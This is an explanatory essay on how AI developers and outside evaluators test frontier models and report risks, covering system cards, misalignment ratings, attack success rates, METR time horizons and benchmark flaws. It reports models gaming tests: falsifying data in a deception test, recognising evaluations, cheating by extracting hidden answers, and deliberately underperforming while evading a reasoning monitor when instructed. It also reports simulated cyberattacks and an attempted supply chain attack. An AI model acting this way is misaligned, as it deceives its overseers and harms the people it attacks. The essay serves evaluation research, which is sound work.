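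The card's summary justifies this mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable for general use. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5's performance differed only modestly, and it still had several of those weaknesses, which Anthropic says limit its ability to replace scarce human experts.

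A comparison like this saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier verdict. If Anthropic's testers underestimated Mythos 5.1, they probably underestimated Opus 5.5 too. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so "below CB-2" may mean different things in documents from different months.

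Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Researchers can apply for wider access if the safeguards block their legitimate work, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic also passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

OpenAI also tests whether a model could help someone develop new biological weapons, as part of its Critical threshold for biology. It gave Astra four prediction tasks, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI set three of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult. Its verdict therefore also depends on judgement, but an outside biologist can at least object to a particular task or number.

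### The "low" rating for misalignment

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasons. It had rated the same risk "very low" for Opus 4.8. Readers can't tell from these labels alone whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

The Risk Report bases the rating on a series of claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low. It also thinks it very unlikely that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Finally, it argues that measures such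 as monitoring and restricted access would probably prevent most of the harm.

Anthropic is less confident in its defences against pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect, and considers catastrophic harm in that case only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The "low" rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. That claim is based partly on tests, and Anthropic lists among its limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

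The tests of Opus 5.5 included an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best scores of any model so far and names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) used five tasks and ten business days of access to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not examine the "low" rating, and it did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. METR worked without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

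The table lists the support each company offers for its main claims. For Opus 5.5, it covers the system card's summary and the structure of the Risk Report.

| Claim | What the reader gets | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Numbers, methods and two examples; the last step is a judgement | Irregular |
| Astra is below Critical in biology | Numbers and methods; experts' judgement behind most thresholds | SecureBio, for related tests |
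| Astra is better aligned than Sol | Numbers, methods and examples | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute |
| Astra's safeguards are sufficient | Numbers for some safeguards; a judgement on the whole | Gray Swan, for one type of attack |
| Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 | A judgement, based on a comparison with Mythos 5.1 | None beside the finding |
| Opus 5.5 poses a "low" misalignment risk | A judgement, supported by a chain of argued claims | None beside the finding; METR did not assess it |

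### Why a clean test does not prove safety

OpenAI's finding on cybersecurity is positive, meaning that Astra can do something dangerous, and two successful attacks are strong evidence for it. Anthropic's findings on CB-2 and misalignment are negative, so it is still possible that a more skilled tester would have found a failure.

A failure can also be so rare that a test misses it. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, the chance of seeing no falsification would have been 0.9983^100, or about 84 per cent. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and saw no falsification. By the method used earlier for the EU's platform audits, the true rate in those trials could still be as high as about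 0.015 per cent. This limit applies only to that task and those prompts.

More runs don't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. At the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked a forbidden target that testers had planted as a temptation, while Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of attempts. OpenAI writes that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

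A related problem with tests of ability is that a model could score badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI did not find that Astra scores badly on purpose without instructions, but the result weakens any argument that a model is safe because it failed a dangerous-capability test.

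### Success rates and the number of tries

The number of tries strongly affects how safe a model appears. Suppose an attack on a model's safeguards succeeds 1 per cent of the time and each try is independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

With ten tries, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Two developers with equally strong safeguards could therefore publish attack success rates of 10 and 63 per cent because one allowed ten tries and the other 100. Readers can't compare success rates based on different numbers of tries unless the developers publish enough detail to convert them.

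OpenAI's results on prompt injection show how much the measures can differ. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks on average, so 0.21 per cent succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

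Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, used a different set of attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 tries would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent against Sol. Both models faced the same scenarios and number of tries, so Astra was clearly more resistant. But the figure doesn't measure how Astra would do against a more persistent attacker. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 8.5 per cent in 15 tries would imply about 0.6 per cent per try and 45 per cent in 100 tries. If Astra always failed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the figure would stay at 8.5 per cent no matter how many tries the attacker made. Gray Swan also reports results for one and ten tries, which helps, but an attacker may make thousands. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later tries may be more likely to succeed.

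In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. The number of challenges solved matters more if an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, and the average success rate matters more if one failure would alert the defenders.

### What the EU asks of a model report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

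Under the Code, a developer sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the evaluations, which makes it harder for the developer to show only favorable ones.

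The Code requires "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility". Internal validity means the test is scientifically sound. One of OpenAI's retired biology tests had a flaw in its internal validity because some trial versions of the model could work out from a label in the test software that only one of five answers was correct. External validity means the results are a good guide to what the model does outside the test. External validity suffers if a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

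In the Code, reproducibility means obtaining consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The Code does not require developers to publish the data and code, so the AI Office may be able to have a test repeated that the public cannot repeat. Developers need to publish only summaries of their model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

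Developers must use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

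Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the voluntary Code, though a signatory that ignores the Code loses an easy way to prove that it complied with the Act. Astra and Opus 5.5 appeared after these powers took effect.

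### Criticisms of self-reporting

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024), published before these models existed, compared real exercises with the research literature and found little agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, how long it should last or what to report. It warned that treating red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". Some of this criticism is now dated, since OpenAI's card for Astra describes tools, effort settings and scoring rules in detail.

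The two companies' results are still hard to compare. Anthropic writes that it sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities in cybersecurity, while OpenAI rates Astra Critical. Astra may well be more dangerous in cybersecurity, but these statements don't prove it because the companies used different definitions and tests. OpenAI's older cards are also a poor guide to progress, because OpenAI warns that most earlier scores shouldn't be compared directly with the new ones after changes in its tests and scoring.

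*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, raises the question of who decides what counts as harm. A company's testers may test thoroughly whether a model helps with weapons but overlook a problem that matters more to, say, a tenant whose landlord uses the model to screen applicants. Involving more of the public helps only if participants can influence what the company tests for and what it does with the results.

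Another criticism is that developers choose what to publish. OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests because newer models had nearly mastered them, which is a good reason but interrupts the record of results across models. In *GPT 5.5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the card for an earlier OpenAI model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. A long card isn't necessarily convincing either. In *Claude Opus 5*, he complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and that the company was "going on vibes".

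Developers do publish some unfavourable results. OpenAI put Astra's reduced monitorability in the opening summary of its card. Anthropic reported that, in tests of agents without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models it evaluated. OpenAI also keeps a log of changes to its card. On 9 September it removed a chart from the section on how Astra reasons about its graders, and on 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. The latest entry, from 29 September, records a new appendix about always-on agents built on Astra. Readers still cannot see tests that a company ran but did not report.

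The developer also judges for itself whether its model's remaining risk is acceptable. A company that has spent heavily on a model and has competitors close behind has an obvious reason to decide that it is. Even honest staff may interpret an ambiguous result too favourably.

Developers reply that only they have full access before release. They can test unfinished versions, read a model's unedited reasoning and switch off its refusals, and they know which changes in training might explain a strange result. This is true, but they can share that access. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio a version of Astra without the usual refusals. Apollo, however, had only three days for testing, and could not compare Astra's awareness of tests with Sol's because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that limited time restricted its analysis of how well monitors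 could follow Astra's reasoning. Giving testers more time would answer part of the criticism without making anything public.

They also reply that some details would help attackers. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the names of the browser and the operating system, since criminals could look for the same flaws before users installed a fix. Developers are also justified in withholding prompts that defeat safeguards and the most dangerous biology questions. It is harder to justify withholding the number of tries, the length of the tests, the rule for counting refusals or the number of failed runs. These details would rarely help an attacker, and readers need them to interpret the published success rates.

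## Published evaluations: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR test models that other organisations built, and they publish many details that developers often leave out, including how many attempts a model made. Their evaluations have no pass mark. AISI and METR measure what a model can do, and governments, companies and researchers decide how to respond. In 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack, and METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon succeeded twice as often as the version AISI first tested, and METR's estimate for Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating.

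### A simulated attack on a company network

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI tested it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

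Each of these exercises tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The full attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. AISI gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it try ten times. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

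Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. On average it finished 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful because it distinguishes a model that always fails at the last step from one that always fails at the first, even though both would have zero completions.

AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", includes computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and failed to complete it. AISI therefore warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

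Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported AISI's result as 2 of 10. The May post doesn't explain whether AISI ran the test again or rescored an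 attempt.

### What ten attempts can show

Going from 3 completions to 6 looks like a large improvement, but ten attempts leave a lot to chance. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

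For 95 per cent confidence, *z* is 1.96. For the earlier checkpoint, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10, so the interval is (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. The table adds the newer checkpoint and two hypothetical results with the same success rates but five times as many attempts.

| Completions | Success rate observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (earlier checkpoint) | 30% | 11–60% |
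| 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 60% | 31–83% |
| 15 of 50 (imaginary) | 30% | 19–44% |
| 30 of 50 (imaginary) | 60% | 46–72% |

The two real intervals overlap between 31 and 60 per cent. Both checkpoints could therefore have the same true success rate, say 45 per cent, and the newer one could have scored higher by chance. The newer one could also be far better, with a rate of 80 per cent against 15. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, and a direct comparison is a better test. If someone wrote the 20 results (9 successes and 11 failures) on cards, shuffled them and dealt two piles of ten, the piles would differ by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. Chance could therefore easily produce the difference between the checkpoints.

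The earlier checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower and the newer one did so three times, which is further evidence of a real improvement. That evidence would be easier to weigh if AISI had reported in its first post how many attempts the earlier checkpoint made.

A single success is enough to show that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, but claims about how often it succeeds or whether it has improved need an interval. The interval accounts only for chance in these attempts. A thousand attempts on the same undefended network would give a very precise success rate, but that rate might not hold on a defended network.

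### How the budget changes the result

AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and expects that a larger budget would have improved its results further. The figure of 3 in 10 therefore applies to a budget of 100 million tokens, and an attacker who used more might do better.

AISI set a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for its separate collection of narrower exercises, and used a simple harness. It estimated that under these constraints Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at similar tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what models can do. It keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to make this kind of estimate. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the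 longest exercises every time.

This choice is sensible for measuring a trend but poor for estimating the worst a determined attacker could do. AISI publishes both kinds of result, so anyone who quotes one of its figures needs to quote the budget too.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed with a given probability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert takes. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may work for much less or much more time than that.

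METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt many of them and averages the times of those who succeed, and for the rest it relies mainly on experts' estimates. The model then tries each task several times, usually between six and eight, and either passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, assuming that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be written as:

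probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half. METR fits *h* and *β* to each model's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. For any probability of success *p*, the horizon is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

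Suppose *h* is 10 hours and *β* is 0.6. The model would succeed at 50 per cent of ten-hour tasks and about 30 per cent of forty-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be 10 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about one hour, so an employer who wanted it to succeed four times out of five should give it tasks no longer than that.

METR compares its figures with the work of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, since an experienced employee would be quicker. Its tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, unlike much office work. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace ten hours of someone's work.

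### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 per cent time horizon in three ways.

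| How METR scored an attempt with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None published |

Each rule has a drawback. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The remaining data did little to narrow the estimate, whose upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

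Which one to use can depend on what the estimate is for. An employer who wants working software should treat cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model escaping its restrictions should look at the cheating rate separately, because a time horizon doesn't show it. METR adds that the rate also depends on the wording of the prompts and task instructions.

METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the time horizon. Readers can see this because METR published all three results. If METR had followed its usual rule and published only 11.3 hours, that figure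 would have looked as reliable as any other on its chart.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. It tells readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

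### A correction that lowered the scores

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every model's curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50 per cent line at a longer task length, so METR had overestimated their horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less.

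METR then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same data. Most reduced the 50 per cent horizons of recent models, but left them within the wide confidence intervals METR had already published. In one experiment, METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. In the original data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which raised the estimate for long tasks.

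The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose questions and solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks this is probably because Opus 4.6 is good at the type of problem in a few of the public tasks, rather than because it learned the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

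Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 per cent of its human testers' individual attempt times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR warns on its chart that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can look for weaknesses too. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used METR's data to show that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. Since the topics of these tasks were public, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Another post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a different statistical model to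 the public data. A statistician who works with METR replied that they had built a similar model and agreed with part of the method.

METR's figures are not necessarily worse than those of organisations that report a single score with no uncertainty. Those organisations' tests may have the same problems, but outsiders cannot check. Many people overstate the precision of METR's method, as one of the method's main authors complained in January, although METR (2026) still stands by the core results. The figures are better evidence for a trend than for a ranking of two models released in the same month. In February, AISI estimated from its own cybersecurity tasks that the length of task models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. From METR's software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement between different tasks is encouraging, although both organisations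 have few long tasks and rely partly on estimated human times.

### Two scores on the same day

A model's score can also depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people, not the share of games it solves. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's owner published two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

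ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, every developer's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort and 99.9 per cent at the lower "high" setting. At maximum effort in both harnesses, it scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. The harness mattered more than the effort, since Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none".

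OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol in July. Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game's history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol scored 38.3 per cent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

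OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but its argument for them is reasonable. People use its models with these features switched on, so a test without them may underestimate what customers get. ARC Prize's argument for the Standard harness is equally reasonable, since a common interface allows a fair comparison between developers. The higher score is usually more relevant to a safety assessment, because criminals would use whichever harness worked best.

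Many news reports mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses, contrasting Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. Astra's score was nearly thirteen times Sol's in the mixed comparison, but about eight times Sol's when both were tested in the Standard harness.

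### Why outsiders can rarely repeat the tests

Anyone with METR's code and data can repeat its calculations, but repeating the tests is much harder, partly because most of the test items are secret to keep developers from training on them. METR has published the questions and solutions for only about 15 per cent of its tasks, and ARC Prize scored Astra on games that the public can't see.

Outsiders may also lack access to the version of the model that was evaluated. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol as well as the final one. Someone who tests the public version may therefore be testing a different one from the evaluators, and even the public version becomes unavailable once the developer withdraws it.

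Money and time are also obstacles. ARC Prize's run of Astra at maximum effort cost about $26,000 in the Standard harness. A METR evaluation involves around 1,000 runs and typically takes one or two weeks, partly because software breaks and several people must review suspicious runs. An academic team could perhaps manage one such test, but not one for every important release.

Elicitation is the least visible obstacle to reproducing a score. METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and adjusts it to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. Another team could make different adjustments in good faith and get a different score. That team can copy METR's choices only if METR describes them in enough detail.

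Outsiders with access to a model can still check a developer's findings by running their own tests. OpenAI's tests had found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software in a test run by AISI.

### When a repeatable test gives wrong answers

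SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from public software projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of automatic tests. The benchmark was very easy to reproduce because anyone could download the problems and run the tests. But many of the tests were not valid, since they did not measure what they were meant to measure.

OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark in 2024, examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose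 another name would fail, however many laboratories repeated the test.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because they had proved difficult. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If a model could solve those only by guessing details like the function's name, even a perfect programmer might score no more than about 84 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent, so further gains could mean models were getting better at guessing or remembering.

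OpenAI found signs that models had memorized parts of the benchmark too. It asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about tasks in the benchmark, and each could reproduce details of at least some of the original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a detail that was missing from the instructions but appeared in the software's later release notes.

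OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The faults could therefore make a model's score too low or too high.

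OpenAI published examples that any programmer can check, and its second audit contradicted its own advice. Both facts count against the suspicion that OpenAI, which competes on these benchmarks, is discrediting tests on which its rivals do well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. It uses 484 of the 500 problems, so its scores may differ slightly from those of developers who use all of them.

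### What evaluation reports leave out

Many of these problems are easier to spot if the evaluator reports how it did the work. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. They scored each report on each of nine points, from zero to two for comprehensive coverage. The average score was 0.86.

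The reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30), what they evaluated (1.25) and how they evaluated it (1.15). They scored much lower on the assessors' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how the developer chose the assessors and who paid them. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the assessors' resources, such as access to the model, computing power and time. Only 3 disclosed anything about conflicts of interest, contracts or how organisations or assessors were selected, and even these mostly described the people who provided human comparisons. Four mentioned peer review or a similar check before publication.

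None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results out of date. For example, a reader who saw only AISI's first post on Mythos Preview would have thought that no model could complete Cooling Tower, although a newer checkpoint of the same model could. An evaluator could avoid this by stating that its result applies to one named checkpoint and lapses when the developer trains the model further.

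The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so a careful evaluation can score low if its report discloses little. A report could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed it. The sample predates the 2026 evaluations of Mythos Preview and Sol. METR's post on Sol describes METR's access and OpenAI's right of approval in unusual detail.

Some experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed cited lack of time as a reason for the omissions, and small organisations may struggle to write longer reports. But stating the number of attempts, the budget, the harness and the model version takes a few lines. Only 2 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers reviewed required or recommended that assessors report their access and resources.

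### New standards for reporting

Several organisations have since tried to set out what evaluators should do and report. The US standards agency NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

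Under the draft, evaluators should define their objective and then choose a benchmark that meets it. Researchers at Princeton University replied that reliability should be a separate objective alongside accuracy. An average score doesn't show whether a model solves the same tasks each time. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks. If one always solves the same 60, its user can learn which tasks to do by hand, but if the other solves a different 60 each time, its user has to check everything.

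A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, concerns the uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST tested a statistical method on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that the method often measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. More precise estimates would help readers judge whether one model really outperformed another, but they could not have revealed the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

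NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red teaming, the interpretation of results or the design of new tests. It also excludes tests of agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, although it notes that many of its practices apply to such tests. AISI's simulated networks and METR's long tasks both test agents, so the document omits some of the questions that matter most for these evaluations, such as how to design the harness. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and a METR protocol for those questions.

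STREAM, a standard proposed by researchers in 2025, sets out what developers should include in their model reports so that outsiders can judge how rigorous their tests were. It began with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It more directly addresses the omissions that Staufer and colleagues found than a guide to running benchmarks does, but it covers a narrower field.

In August 2026 NIST published another draft to help organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on a standard test, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital could test a model on the tasks its own staff perform and learn more than it would from a general benchmark. But hospitals that designed different tests could compare their results only if they agreed on what to report.

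## Responsible disclosure of flaws and incidents

Responsible disclosure means describing a flaw first to the people who can repair it. This reduces the risk of misuse, because a description clear enough for an engineer to repair the flaw is often clear enough for a criminal to exploit it. Publishing a way to make a model reveal private data therefore carries a risk that publishing a benchmark score rarely does. AI companies now also use the term when they report incidents, in which a system has already done something it should not have.

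### From private report to publication

Responsible disclosure has five steps: a private report, confirmation by the company that receives it, an agreed delay, repair and publication. The delay keeps the flaw secret from attackers while engineers work on it, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to act.

ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) is the main standard on responsible disclosure. ISO, the international standards body, confirmed in 2024 that it remains current. The standard gives requirements and recommendations for vendors, the companies that make the product, including guidelines on how to receive a report.

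OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. A report under this policy typically describes the possible harm and the affected versions, and gives steps for reproducing the flaw or a working demonstration. Where feasible, OpenAI adds a ready-made copy of the environment in which the demonstration works. A security engineer who did not find the flaw checks the report before OpenAI sends it.

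One demonstration is enough, without an evaluator's measured rate or an auditor's opinion, but it has to work in someone else's hands.

### The 2023 report on ChatGPT

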